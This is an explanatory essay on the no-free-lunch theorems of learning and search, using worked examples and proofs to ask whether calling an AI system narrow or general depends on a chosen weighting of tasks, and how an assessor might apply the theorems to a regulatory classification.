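# No-free-lunch theorems and whether an AI system's generality depends on the choice of tasks

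## What has to be decided when an AI system is called narrow or general

People call an AI system narrow when it does well in one domain and general when it does well across many. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results from the 1990s about learning and search, give a reason to think these labels depend on the choice of problems as well as on the system. Under these theorems, all methods of learning or search perform the same on average over every possible problem, if each problem counts equally. A system can therefore outperform others only on some problems, so whoever calls it general has already decided, explicitly or implicitly, which problems count.

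Suppose an assessor has to classify a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. The system does this extremely well but cannot draft a letter, plan a delivery route or play chess. The assessor would probably be right to call it narrow, but that verdict depends on comparing structure prediction with letters, routes and chess. A structural biologist might instead list forty tasks, such as predicting the structures of single proteins, the structures of proteins bound to each other or to drugs, and the effects of mutations. A system that did well on most of these would look broad. Conversely, a chat assistant that handles forty kinds of office work looks general until someone adds robot control, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction to the list and gives them most of the weight.

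The classification matters because some laws and safety proposals treat specialist systems more leniently than general ones, on the rough assumption that a system confined to one domain can do only limited damage outside it. An assessor who wrongly calls a capable system narrow exempts it from checks it should have faced, and the opposite mistake burdens a research tool with duties that legislators meant for other kinds of systems. The developer usually knows the system best but also has a stake in which list of tasks the assessor uses.

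### The terms

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses a toy example that helps define the terms. Every morning you get a bowl of oatmeal, and before eating it you predict whether it will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings.

A *learner* is a procedure that takes data and returns predictions for cases it has not seen. It doesn't have to be sensible. "Predict the same as yesterday", "predict the opposite of yesterday" and "always predict tasty", which doesn't use the data, are all learners. There are 128 possible learners over just three mornings. An AI system whose parameters no longer change is also a learner, one that doesn't use further data.

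A *task* is one problem to solve, with a rule for scoring the result. In the oatmeal example, a task is one particular run of mornings (such as tasty, tasty, not tasty), and the score is the share of correct predictions. For the protein system, a task might be one protein's sequence, scored by how close the predicted atom positions are to the measured ones. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formally defines a task as an environment that supplies observations, paired with a function that turns the whole record of the interaction into a number. This definition also covers work with many steps.

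A *task distribution* assigns weights, summing to one, to the tasks on which someone judges a system. An exam with fifty equal questions, for example, gives each question a weight of one fiftieth and every other task a weight of zero. Every benchmark does something similar, at least implicitly. The *uniform distribution over tasks* gives every logically possible task the same weight. If each of three mornings can be with or without oatmeal, there are eight possible sequences, and each gets a weight of one eighth.

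An *inductive bias* is a learner's built-in preference for some answers over others that fit the data equally well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) begin *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* with the example of the sunrise. The sun having risen every day so far does not logically imply that it will rise tomorrow, so anyone who expects it to is relying on such a preference. Their second example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 as a clock's does at 12. An unknown rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and the task is to predict what it does to 0. Most people guess that the rule returns whatever number it receives, which gives 0. But the rule x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three observations, and it gives 9.

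The preference for the first rule over the cubic comes from the person or learner looking at the data, not from the three observations. The first rule is simpler in that it belongs to the straight-line rules, a family with only 361 members, and a match with a member of a small family is less likely to be luck. But the cubic also belongs to a family of 361, made by adding x³ − 4x² to each straight-line rule. That family was chosen to suit the data, but the observations alone can't be used to tell which of the two families was chosen that way.

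A *specialist system* is an AI system, such as the protein predictor, that performs well in one domain and poorly or not at all elsewhere. Applying this definition requires sorting tasks into domains before scoring the system.

A *generality score* is a system's average score across tasks, weighted by a stated task distribution. Suppose the protein system scores 96 out of 100 on structure prediction and 0 on letter-writing. Its generality score is 48 with equal weights and 86.4 with nine tenths of the weight on structure prediction, although the system has not changed. Majumdar defines a stricter measure as the highest score a system reaches on all but a small fraction of the weight. If that fraction is one tenth, the protein system gets 0 under the equal weighting and 96 under the unequal one, a larger change than in the average. Both measures also depend on a budget of computing power,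 memory, time, training examples and outside tools, because a system that is allowed to use other software is in effect a different system.

### The puzzle

The argument that "general" has no meaning by itself runs in three steps.

Over the eight possible runs of three mornings, a learner that always predicts "tasty" gets everything right in one run and everything wrong in another. A third of its predictions are wrong in three of the runs and two thirds are wrong in the other three, so its average error is one half. A learner that predicts "same as yesterday", and guesses "tasty" on the first morning, also gets everything right when all three mornings are tasty. The run it gets entirely wrong is "not tasty, tasty, not tasty" instead of three bad mornings in a row, but its overall tally is the same. The two learners therefore tie, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that all 128 learners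 have this tally. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, the theorist David Wolpert (1996) showed more generally that, loosely, for any two learners, as many possible targets favour the one as favour the other.

A learner can therefore have an advantage only on some tasks, and it must have a disadvantage on others. Schaffer (1994) argued in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by an equal degree of bad performance in others. On this view, the protein system succeeds because its inductive bias suits the way real proteins fold, and it would do worse than guessing on many other logically possible pairings of sequences with shapes. Someone who distrusts the uniform distribution can still accept most of this step. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who distrust it, defend a weaker claim that involves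 no weighting, namely that for any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly while some other learner does well.

If every advantage is an advantage only on some tasks, then calling a system general seems to require someone to choose a list of tasks or a weighting of them. Majumdar draws the strongest form of this conclusion, that claims that a system has artificial general intelligence are "not false but undefined" when they don't state a task distribution.

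Majumdar rejects two familiar ways of trying to avoid the choice of tasks. The first is to define a general system as one that can solve any problem. If "any" is meant literally, the problems include some that no computer program can solve, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop running. If "any" covers only a restricted class, then whether a system counts as general depends on the restriction, which someone had to choose. The second is to appeal to human ability. But humans differ in schooling, culture and tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to measure them. Human ability is also uneven, since people easily handle the unspoken side of conversation but fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine.

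Part of the strong conclusion comes from the definition, though. If a generality score is an average under a task distribution, it trivially needs a distribution. A critic could propose a comparison without weights, in which one system is more general than another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. Over the full set of possible tasks, no learner can be more general than another in this sense, because its average would then be higher, and the no-free-lunch theorems show that all the averages are equal. Over a shorter list of tasks, one system can easily be more general than another. A chat assistant that matched the protein system on structures and could also write letters would score higher under any weighting that gave letters some weight, so the assessor could rank the two without choosing the weights.

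Saying that generality is relative to a weighting of tasks does not make every weighting equally good. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, insists that the theorems use the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing learners and in no sense recommend it. How well a learner performs depends on how closely it fits the distribution of problems it actually meets. The assessor's difficulty is then to determine what that distribution is and how anyone could know it.

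### From Hume to Wolpert

The worry is much older than machine learning. David Hume published it in 1739, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, and again more briefly in 1748. Bread has nourished us so far, so we expect the next loaf to do the same, and Hume asked what reasoning supports that expectation. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his answer as a dilemma. Pure logic cannot supply the reasoning, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot supply it either, because an argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. In the twentieth century, Nelson Goodman added that even this assumption would not be enough, because the past contains too many patterns. His example works like the cubic rule above. Something is "grue" if it is green when someone observes it before a certain date, and blue otherwise. As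 the revised entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to opposite predictions about later emeralds.

Computer scientists met the problem when they tried to build learners. Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner needs some bias to go beyond its stored examples, and the field has widely accepted this since. Schaffer in 1994 and Wolpert in 1996 made the point mathematically exact by taking every possible target into account. (Wolpert had a version by 1992, and credits the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler.) Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the results as a mathematical counterpart to the first half of Hume's dilemma, because the results show that we can suppose a given learner does badly without contradiction.

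One early objection came from Rao and colleagues (1995). Their paper, *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted that Schaffer's law was true but argued that adding up performance without regard to how probable each target is matters only in a uniformly random universe. Nobody could learn anything in such a universe, so all learners would, unsurprisingly, do equally well there. Wolpert's rejoinder, that showing the real world is not uniform does not by itself show which learner suits it, still stands.

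### The assessor's questions

The assessor therefore has four questions to answer. The order matters, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. Does the theorem apply to this case? The tie depends on conditions, among them how one weights the tasks and whether the scoring leaves out cases that the learner has already seen. Where the conditions fail, the theorem gives no reason to think that the system's advantage must cancel out.

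2. What justifies the weighting? An assessor who rejects the uniform distribution needs grounds for putting another in its place. The grounds might be evidence that real tasks share some structure, or a general argument for giving simpler possibilities more weight, or just the purpose of the law that the assessor is applying.

3. How sensitive is the verdict? The parties may disagree about the exact weights and still agree on a range of task distributions that they all accept as reasonable, which one can call the *admissible set*. If the protein system comes out narrow under every distribution in that set, the assessor can record the verdict and leave the disagreement alone.

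4. Who chooses? When the verdict changes from one admissible distribution to another, neither the system's test results nor the mathematics will settle it. Somebody has to pick the weights, and the developer, the regulator and the people whom the system might harm may each want different ones.

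## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove and when they apply

Several results share the name "no free lunch", and an assessor who relies on one should know which. Some prove that every method gets the same average score over a stated set of problems, while others prove only that every method fails on some problem that another method can solve. Some concern prediction and others concern search, and equal average scores require weaker conditions in search than in prediction.

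### The tie in prediction

The oatmeal example has a short proof. Take any of the 128 learners and record, for each run of three mornings, which of its predictions were right. You can reconstruct the run from that record. The learner's first guess doesn't depend on any data, so if you know whether it was right, you know what the first morning was like. You can then work out the learner's second guess, and repeat the reasoning for the second and third mornings. The eight possible runs therefore produce eight different records. Only eight records are possible, so each occurs exactly once. One has no mistakes, three have one, three have two, and one has three.

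The proof assumes nothing about the learner except that its guesses depend only on earlier mornings, so a foolish learner has the same tally as a sensible one. The proof works for any number of mornings. Over ten mornings, every learner guesses correctly every morning in one of the 1,024 runs and makes exactly five mistakes in 252 of them.

Learners with the same tally can behave very differently from run to run. The table gives the share of wrong predictions for two of the learners. T means a tasty morning, and N means one that is not.

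| Run | Always "tasty" | "Same as yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| TNT | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| TNN | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| NTT | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| NTN | 2/3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NNN | 1 | 1/3 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

"Same as yesterday" does better in two runs and worse in three, but makes up the difference in the last run with two fewer mistakes. The wins and losses balance in total size but not necessarily in number, so Wolpert's statement that as many targets favour one learner as favour the other is only loosely true.

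A learner can also change how widely its errors spread by predicting probabilities instead of making definite guesses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that a more cautious learner has fewer runs with a very low or very high error. Its average error is still one half if error is the distance between the prediction and the outcome.

### Cases the learner has not seen

The original theorems are about classification, where a learner sees some labelled examples and then labels others. Suppose each bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways to label them tasty or not. A learner sees the labels of six kinds and has to guess the other two. Four labellings fit what it has seen. Whatever it guesses, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in the last, so its average error is one half. This is true whatever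 the first six labels are, so the average error across all 256 labellings is also one half.

Wolpert's theorem extends this to situations where the link between features and labels is partly random, so that a hot, bright, smelly bowl might be tasty 70% of the time. If there are finitely many kinds of case and two possible labels, and all the ways the labels could depend on the features are weighted uniformly, then every learner's expected error rate on cases not in the training data (its *off-training-set error*) is one half.

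Engineers often choose between learners by cross-validation, hiding part of the training data, testing each candidate on the hidden part and keeping the best. Wolpert pointed out that under the theorem's conditions this does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst. He had already proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, an early version of the work, that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify expecting a learner that reproduces its training data to do well on other cases.

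Two details of the scoring matter a great deal here.

The tie disappears if the score includes cases the learner has already seen. In the example with eight kinds of bowl, a learner that memorises its six labels and guesses the rest has an average error of 1/8 over all eight kinds. A perverse learner that contradicts everything it saw averages 7/8. Most learning theory counts the cases already seen. Wolpert thought it more natural to leave them out, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this isn't clearly better when labels are partly random, because the learner still has something to estimate about familiar cases. The choice depends on what the system will be used for. A spam filter receives many near-copies of old messages, and remembering them is part of its job. In a test of whether a system can handle new problems, remembered answers make the score misleading.

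The tie also depends on the *loss function*, the rule that turns a guess and a true answer into a penalty. The theorem as stated uses zero-one loss, where the penalty is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one. Suppose instead that the answer is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and the penalty is the squared distance from the truth. The average penalty is then 2/3 for always guessing 1 and 5/3 for always guessing 0. This advantage comes from guessing the middle value, and it would be just as large for a learner that ignored its data. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert accepted that learners can differ in this way, but showed that each learner still ties on average with a "randomized" version of itself.

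The simple version of the tie doesn't cover the protein system, because the system's score depends on how far the predicted atoms are from the measured ones. This exception is fairly technical, though, since nobody thinks the system succeeds on real proteins by guessing a middling shape every time.

### A version with no weighting

The weaker claim that Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend, which needs no weighting, has a proof of its own. The textbook version comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*. It covers tasks with two labels and zero-one loss, and a learner whose training set has fewer than half as many examples as there are possible cases. For every such learner, there is a task with these properties:

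- some rule labels every case correctly, so another learner could succeed perfectly;
- with probability at least 1/7 over the choice of training examples, the learner's error is at least 1/8.

The error here includes cases that the learner has already seen, so this version doesn't depend on Wolpert's way of scoring.

For the proof, suppose the learner gets m training examples. Pick 2m possible cases and make each equally likely to come up. The learner sees at most m of them. Take one unseen case and pair up the labellings that differ only on it. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same guess for both and is wrong about exactly one. Averaged over all labellings, its error on that case is 1/2. At least half the cases are unseen, so its average error over all the cases is at least 1/4, and for some labelling its error must be at least as high as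 that average.

The constants 1/8 and 1/7 come from the last step. If the learner's error reached 1/8 with a probability below 1/7, its average error would be below 1/4 even if it got everything wrong on those training sets. The bound gets worse for the learner as the number of possible cases grows. In an exercise, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David replace the 1/4 with 1/2 − 1/(2k) when there are at least k times as many cases as training examples. With ten times as many, some task gives the learner an expected error of at least 45%. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the main theorem.

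The proof averages over labellings only to show that a bad task exists, so the result doesn't assume that the labellings are equally likely. But the conclusion is much weaker than a tie between systems, because a system could fail on one obscure task and still do well on every task an assessor would think to list.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls results like this "absolute" because they don't depend on a weighting, and proves several for learners that predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. In the simplest case, a learner succeeds on a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. Every learner then has an "evil twin" that succeeds on none of the same sequences, such as the learner that always makes the opposite guess. But every learner also has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and on at least one more sequence. Given a sequence on which the original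 learner fails, one such rival predicts that sequence until the data differ from it, then copies the original learner.

In this setting, one learner can have a strictly wider range than another without anyone choosing weights, although no learner has the widest range. Over a finite set of all possible tasks, the tie means that no learner can have a strictly wider range than another. The difference is that Belot's standard of success allows any finite number of mistakes, so it is hard to use when an assessor has only a few weeks for testing.

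### The tie in search

The aim of a search problem is to find a good option among finitely many candidates by trying them one at a time. The candidates might be delivery routes, and trying a route shows how much it costs. A function assigns a value to each candidate, and a search method chooses the next candidate based on the values it has found so far.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that for any two methods a and b, any number of evaluations m and any sequence of values v,

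Σ P(v | f, m, a) = Σ P(v | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible function f. In words, if all functions are equally likely, every method has the same chance of finding any particular sequence of values. It follows that all methods tie on any score that depends only on the values found. A method that climbs towards higher values is no better at finding the maximum than one that descends.

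One can check this by hand with three candidates, each with a value of 0 or 1, which gives eight possible functions. Suppose a method tries two different candidates and its score is the best value it finds. The first candidate it tries has the value 1 in four of the functions, so the score is already 1 in those. In the other four, whichever candidate it tries next has the value 1 in exactly two. The score is therefore 1 in six of the eight functions, and the average is 0.75 however the method chooses the second candidate.

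A method that tried the same candidate twice would average only 0.5. Wolpert and Macready avoid this complication by counting only evaluations of new candidates, even though many real search programs revisit old ones. They also leave out running time, so a method that takes a year to choose each candidate ties with one that takes a second. The theorem covers methods that make random choices, but it doesn't cover some of the methods engineers use for routes and schedules. Branch and bound, for example, evaluates partial solutions and uses the results to rule out whole groups of candidates, so it uses information beyond the values of complete candidates.

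In the same small example, the weights decide which method wins. A method that tries the first and then the second candidate fails to find a 1 only on 000 and 001, while one that tries the first and then the third fails only on 000 and 010. They tie under equal weights because each fails on two functions. If 001 has a weight of 0.3 and neither 000 nor 010 has any, the first method succeeds 70% of the time and the second always succeeds. Wolpert and Macready describe this dependence on the weights geometrically, as how closely a method is aligned with the distribution of problems.

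They also show that two methods with the same average score can differ in how much each one beats the other by. For example, suppose method A scores 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 30 on 31 problems. Method B scores one point more than A on each of the first thirty and 0 on the last. Both have the same scores in a different order, so their averages are equal. But A beats B by 30 points on the last problem, while B never beats A by more than one. An assessor who worries about rare, severe failures might care more about this difference than about the average.

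### The exact condition for a tie

Few people want to average over every possible function, so it matters which smaller sets also produce a tie. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, when all functions in a set have equal weight, all search methods tie on every score based on the values found if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that relabelling the inputs of any function in the set, in any way, gives a function that is also in the set.

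The set {100, 010, 001} is closed under permutation, because moving the 1 always produces another member of the set. Any order of trying the candidates finds the 1 on the first attempt for one function, the second for another and the third for the last, an average of 2. Without 001, the remaining set {100, 010} is not closed. Trying its candidates from left to right then takes 1.5 attempts on average, while starting at the right-hand end takes 2.5.

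Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, extended the condition to arbitrary weightings. They group the functions by how often each value occurs. With three candidates and two values, there are four groups: 000 alone, the three functions with a single 1, the three with two 1s, and 111 alone. Search methods tie if and only if all the functions within each group have the same weight. Weights can differ by any amount between groups, so a weighting of 0.7 on 000 and 0.1 on each function with a single 1 still produces a tie, even though it is far from uniform. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, call such a weighting "block uniform".

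Showing that a distribution of search problems isn't uniform is therefore not enough to show that some methods do better than others on average. All methods still tie, for instance, if each candidate independently has a 90% chance of being good. Even when methods tie, they may all find a good candidate in relatively few attempts. Igel and Toussaint show that when the condition holds, any method needs an average of (N + 1)/(n + 1) attempts to find a good candidate, where N is the number of candidates and n is the number of good ones. With a million candidates and a thousand good ones, that is about 999 attempts.

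Closure under permutation is a condition for no-free-lunch results in search, although people often quote it as the condition for no-free-lunch results in general. In prediction, for all learners to tie on two-label tasks with zero-one loss, each unseen case must be equally likely to have either label, whatever the training data were. If each unseen case instead independently has a 90% chance of being tasty, a learner that always predicts "tasty" is wrong 10% of the time, and one that never does is wrong 90% of the time.

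Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result*, restates the search condition in a form that is easier to test against a real case. A tie holds if and only if the values found so far never give a reason to prefer one untried candidate to another. The values can indicate how many good candidates remain, but not where they are. Suppose someone samples a thousand candidates from each of two regions, and the averages are 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Under the theorem's conditions, this is no reason to take the next sample from the first region, so anyone who would favor that region because of its higher average is rejecting the conditions.

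### Whether practical problems escape

Closed sets are rare, but their rarity doesn't prove that the theorem never applies in practice. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* (Igel and Toussaint, 2001) counts them. A closed set must contain all or none of each group described above. With three candidates and two values there are four groups, so 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed. With four candidates there are five groups, and 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets are closed. The share falls from about 6% to about 0.05% with one extra candidate, and it continues to shrink extremely fast. Similarly, a randomly chosen weighting satisfies the corresponding condition with probability zero.

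Nobody draws a class of practical problems at random from all possible sets, so the share of sets that are closed is not direct evidence of whether a particular class is closed. The count also treats every set as equally likely, which is the same kind of assumption that critics dislike in the theorem.

Counting closed sets also doesn't show how much methods can differ in performance on the sets that aren't closed. Twenty candidates with values of 0 or 1 give 1,048,576 functions. If we remove a single function that has one 1 and nineteen 0s, the remaining set isn't closed, but the average scores of any two methods over it differ by at most about one millionth when scores run from 0 to 1. The set {100, 010} isn't closed either, and there the best order is a whole attempt faster than the worst. Marshall and Hinton address the more useful question of how large a difference in performance a set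 that isn't closed can produce.

Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, based on the fact that in most practical problems some candidates are neighbours, such as two delivery routes that differ only in the order of two stops. Suppose the problems in some class never put the best candidate next to the worst. Relabelling the candidates can always make those two neighbours, so the class isn't closed under relabelling. A class also isn't closed if all its members have fewer than the maximum possible number of local minima (candidates that are better than all their neighbours). This is a reason to expect practical classes to fail the closure condition, but it doesn't measure how badly they fail it. Igel and Toussaint write that a failure of the condition provides only the possibility of a "Free Appetizer".

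Streeter reaches a similar conclusion by counting short programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that computes it. The set of functions with a complexity of at most k bits has fewer than 2^(k+1) members, because there are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs that short. Unless k is tiny, the set includes very simple functions, such as the remainder after dividing a candidate's number by the number of possible values. But such a function can have far more rearrangements than the set has members. The set then leaves some of them out, and the algorithms no longer all tie.

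The argument works even when the limit on program length is very large. If 32 bytes describe a candidate and one byte describes its value, the limit can be up to about 9 × 10⁷⁷ bits, far longer than any program a computer could store. Streeter proves the same for a *universal prior*, a weighting of all computable possibilities that favors those with shorter programs. Such a prior gives a simple function substantial weight, and the function has too many rearrangements for all of them to get the same weight.

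Streeter notes that when the methods don't all tie, at least one beats another on some score, but that score may be one nobody would use. The proofs don't show that any method beats random search.

In 2002, Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved an "almost no free lunch" theorem, which shows that a search method that does well on one function does badly on many similar ones. Suppose 30 bits describe each candidate. That gives about a billion candidates, which can be divided into 1,048,576 blocks of 1,024. A method that makes 1,024 evaluations can visit at most 1,024 blocks, so some block has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of being visited. Now take a function on which the method does well and put a new best value in that block. The new function differs from the old one on a tiny share of candidates, but the method will almost certainly miss its best value. Droste, Jansen and Wegener also show that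 many such functions are only slightly more complex than the original, so restricting a method to simple functions isn't enough to prevent failure. Like the worst-case theorem for learners, this theorem proves that hard problems exist but doesn't establish how often they occur in practice.

### Applying the theorem to a classification

An assessor who meets a no-free-lunch argument can check it in this order.

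1. Identify the version. A tie on average and the existence of one bad task support very different conclusions, and only the tie needs a weighting.
2. Look at the score. For prediction, it should leave out cases from the training data and use zero-one loss or something similar. For search, it should depend only on the values found at new candidates. If running time or the cost of computing counts towards the score, the search theorem doesn't cover it.
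3. Ask what information the method gets. The search theorem assumes that a method learns about a problem only by trying candidates.
4. Test the weighting. In search, ask whether the values found so far could ever be a reason to prefer one untried candidate to another. In prediction, ask whether the training data could ever make one answer to a new case more likely than another. If the answer is yes, the exact tie fails.
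5. Estimate the gap. A failed condition doesn't reveal which method wins or by how much, so somebody has to test the methods on tasks drawn from the weighting in question.

For the protein system, the argument fails at the fourth step, if not earlier. Any list of tasks a structural biologist would accept contains proteins with similar sequences and similar shapes, so known structures are evidence about new ones. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the system to score the same as a guesser on that list. It also doesn't help decide whether the system is narrow, because that depends on its scores on the other tasks the assessor includes.

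The opposite mistake is to take the failure of one of the theorems' conditions as evidence for a particular method. Wolpert and Macready respond, much as Wolpert did to Rao and colleagues, that the method has to reflect the actual structure of the problems.

Both mistakes are easy to make with benchmarks. Wolpert and Macready sensibly warn against generalising from a few sample problems to others, but their warning doesn't make the results on those problems wrong. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) examines when the theorem's average stops reflecting benchmark results, starting with a set of binary functions small enough to enumerate completely. The theorem guarantees equal averages only under uniform sampling from a closed set. A benchmark is usually a short list of problems that somebody picked, so one method can win on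 it without contradicting the theorem.

Engineers can still justify standard methods such as cross-validation despite the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the theorems treat a learner as a fixed mapping from data to conclusions, whereas many standard methods also take as input a model that the engineer chooses for the problem at hand. Relative to that model, learning theory provides guarantees for cross-validation that anti-cross-validation lacks. The engineer still has to defend the choice of model, but can do so for one application at a time.

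Averaged over all possible problems, a specialist system performs the same as any other method. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer specialists, though people also cite it as one, arguing that a method can outperform others only by fitting its problems. The protein system and a chat assistant both offset their successes with worse performance on other logically possible tasks, but the theorem doesn't require those to be tasks that anyone cares about.

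If the only runs in the oatmeal table that ever occur are three good mornings and three bad ones, "same as yesterday" does as well as "always tasty" on the good run and much better on the bad one. It makes extra mistakes only in runs where the oatmeal changes from one morning to the next, so if those runs never happen, its wider range doesn't make it less accurate. Real systems may well face a trade-off between breadth and accuracy because data and computing power are limited, but that trade-off has to be measured, since it doesn't follow from the theorem.

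## Testing the claim that real-world tasks share structure

Most people who reject the no-free-lunch argument say that real tasks are nothing like a random draw from all possible tasks. They usually argue that the uniform distribution builds in a strange assumption, and that the tasks people care about share enough structure for one learner to do well on many of them. The case against the uniform distribution is strong. The evidence for shared structure is decent, but it settles less about generality than people often suppose.

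### Why the uniform distribution is not neutral

Giving every possible task the same weight amounts to a very strong belief about the world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example in which you see a sequence of one million 1s and have to predict whether the next digit is 1 or 0. If all sequences are equally likely, half of those that start with a million 1s continue with another 1 and half continue with a 0, so you should treat the two answers as equally probable. Anyone who adopts the uniform distribution therefore has to accept that a million observations tell them nothing about the next digit.

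Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this observation back at least to George Boole, who wrote in 1854 that if every ball in a bag is as likely to be black as white, past draws do not affect what to expect from later ones. They also cite a more recent version by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in which the uniform distribution over endless sequences of 0s and 1s gives a probability of one to the set of sequences that no computer program can generate. Someone who starts from this distribution is certain, before seeing any data, that the world follows no computable pattern.

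In 1992 Wolpert wrote only that pure reasoning cannot rule out a world in which tasks are uniformly distributed, a modest claim that is hard to dispute. By 1996 he was arguing that the uniform distribution has a special status. He wrote that, across all possible weightings of tasks, as many favour one learner as favour another, so the uniform distribution is the average case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over weightings requires a weighting of the weightings, and that Wolpert again chose a uniform one without defending it.

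Sterkenburg and Grünwald also think that critics such as Rao and colleagues accepted the burden of proof too readily. These critics defended a non-uniform distribution by conjecturing that our world has strong regularities, when they could have asked Wolpert to justify the uniform one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald even doubt that a probability distribution over all possible tasks means anything. If it represents someone's beliefs, it need not be uniform, because philosophers and statisticians long ago abandoned the idea that ignorance requires equal probabilities. If it represents physical chances, someone has to describe the process that generates tasks with those chances.

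These doubts apply to every distribution presented as a fact about the universe, including the non-uniform ones that critics prefer. A generality score avoids them because its weights can represent how much each task counts and don't have to be probabilities of anything.

### Supplying the assumption separately

If no learner can do without an inductive bias, the engineer can supply one for each job, as with the standard methods that Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend. In one of these, empirical risk minimisation, the engineer writes down a list of candidate rules as the model, and the method picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Suppose the list has |F| rules and the n training examples are independent draws from the same source as the later cases. The method's expected error is then higher than that of the best rule on the list by at most

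√(ln |F| / 2n).

With a million rules and 10,000 examples, this comes to 2.6 percentage points, whatever the source of the examples is. A perverse method that picked the rule with the most mistakes would have an expected error within 2.6 points of the worst rule on the list. There is therefore a good reason to prefer minimising mistakes to maximising them, and it doesn't depend on any weighting of tasks. (The bound counts repeated cases, which Wolpert's score leaves out, but the two measures nearly coincide when cases rarely repeat.)

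This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because the bound gives no information about how good the best rule on the list is. If every rule is wrong half the time, the method will pick one that is wrong half the time, and another method with a better list will beat it. The bias is in the list, which other people can inspect and dispute.

An engineer who uses one list for spam and another for proteins can justify each choice. But a company that sells a general AI system is offering one that works without an engineer choosing a new list for every task. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the method and the model are hard to separate in deep learning, which most current AI systems use. Anyone who expects one system to do well on many tasks therefore seems to need the stronger claim that a single bias suits them all.

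### Measuring structure by program length

Goldblum and colleagues make that stronger claim, and the bias they mean is a preference for simplicity. They measure the simplicity of a string of data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because the 16-character Python program print("1"*10**6) produces it. The first million digits of π look patternless, but their complexity is also low because a short program can calculate them. But a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

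The uniform distribution puts practically all its weight on strings without any structure that a program could exploit, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At most one string in 1,024 has a program that is 11 or more bits shorter than the string. The share of million-bit strings that a program could cut to half their length is at most 2 to the power of −499,999.

No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, but compressing the data and adding the size of the decompression program gives an upper limit. Goldblum and colleagues did this with a large collection of Amazon reviews, which compressed to 393 megabytes in its original order and 837 megabytes after random shuffling. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes in its original order and 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling. Both results are astronomically unlikely for uniformly random data,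 but few people would have expected reviews or speech to be random. With this method of compression, the compressed reviews were over 50% smaller in their original order than when shuffled, while the compressed speech was only about 14% smaller.

For a learner, what matters is whether the labels follow from the inputs, and here Goldblum and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. It uses classifiers that give a probability to each possible label. A classifier's cross-entropy, CE, is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the correct label, so a lower figure is better. Guessing evenly among C classes gives ln C. Suppose that n cases have labels drawn uniformly at random. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every classifier p then satisfies

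CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c),

where K(p) is the classifier's own Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant that depends on the language.

The proof uses the classifier to compress the labels. If a classifier predicts labels well, you can give short codes to the labels it gives high probability, and anyone who has the classifier can decode them. The codes and the classifier together are then a compressed version of the labels. Random labels almost never compress, so the codes can't save many more bits than it takes to describe the classifier. With two classes, a million cases and a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe, the codes save at most about 10,000 of the million bits, so the classifier's cross-entropy is at least 0.686 nats per label, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

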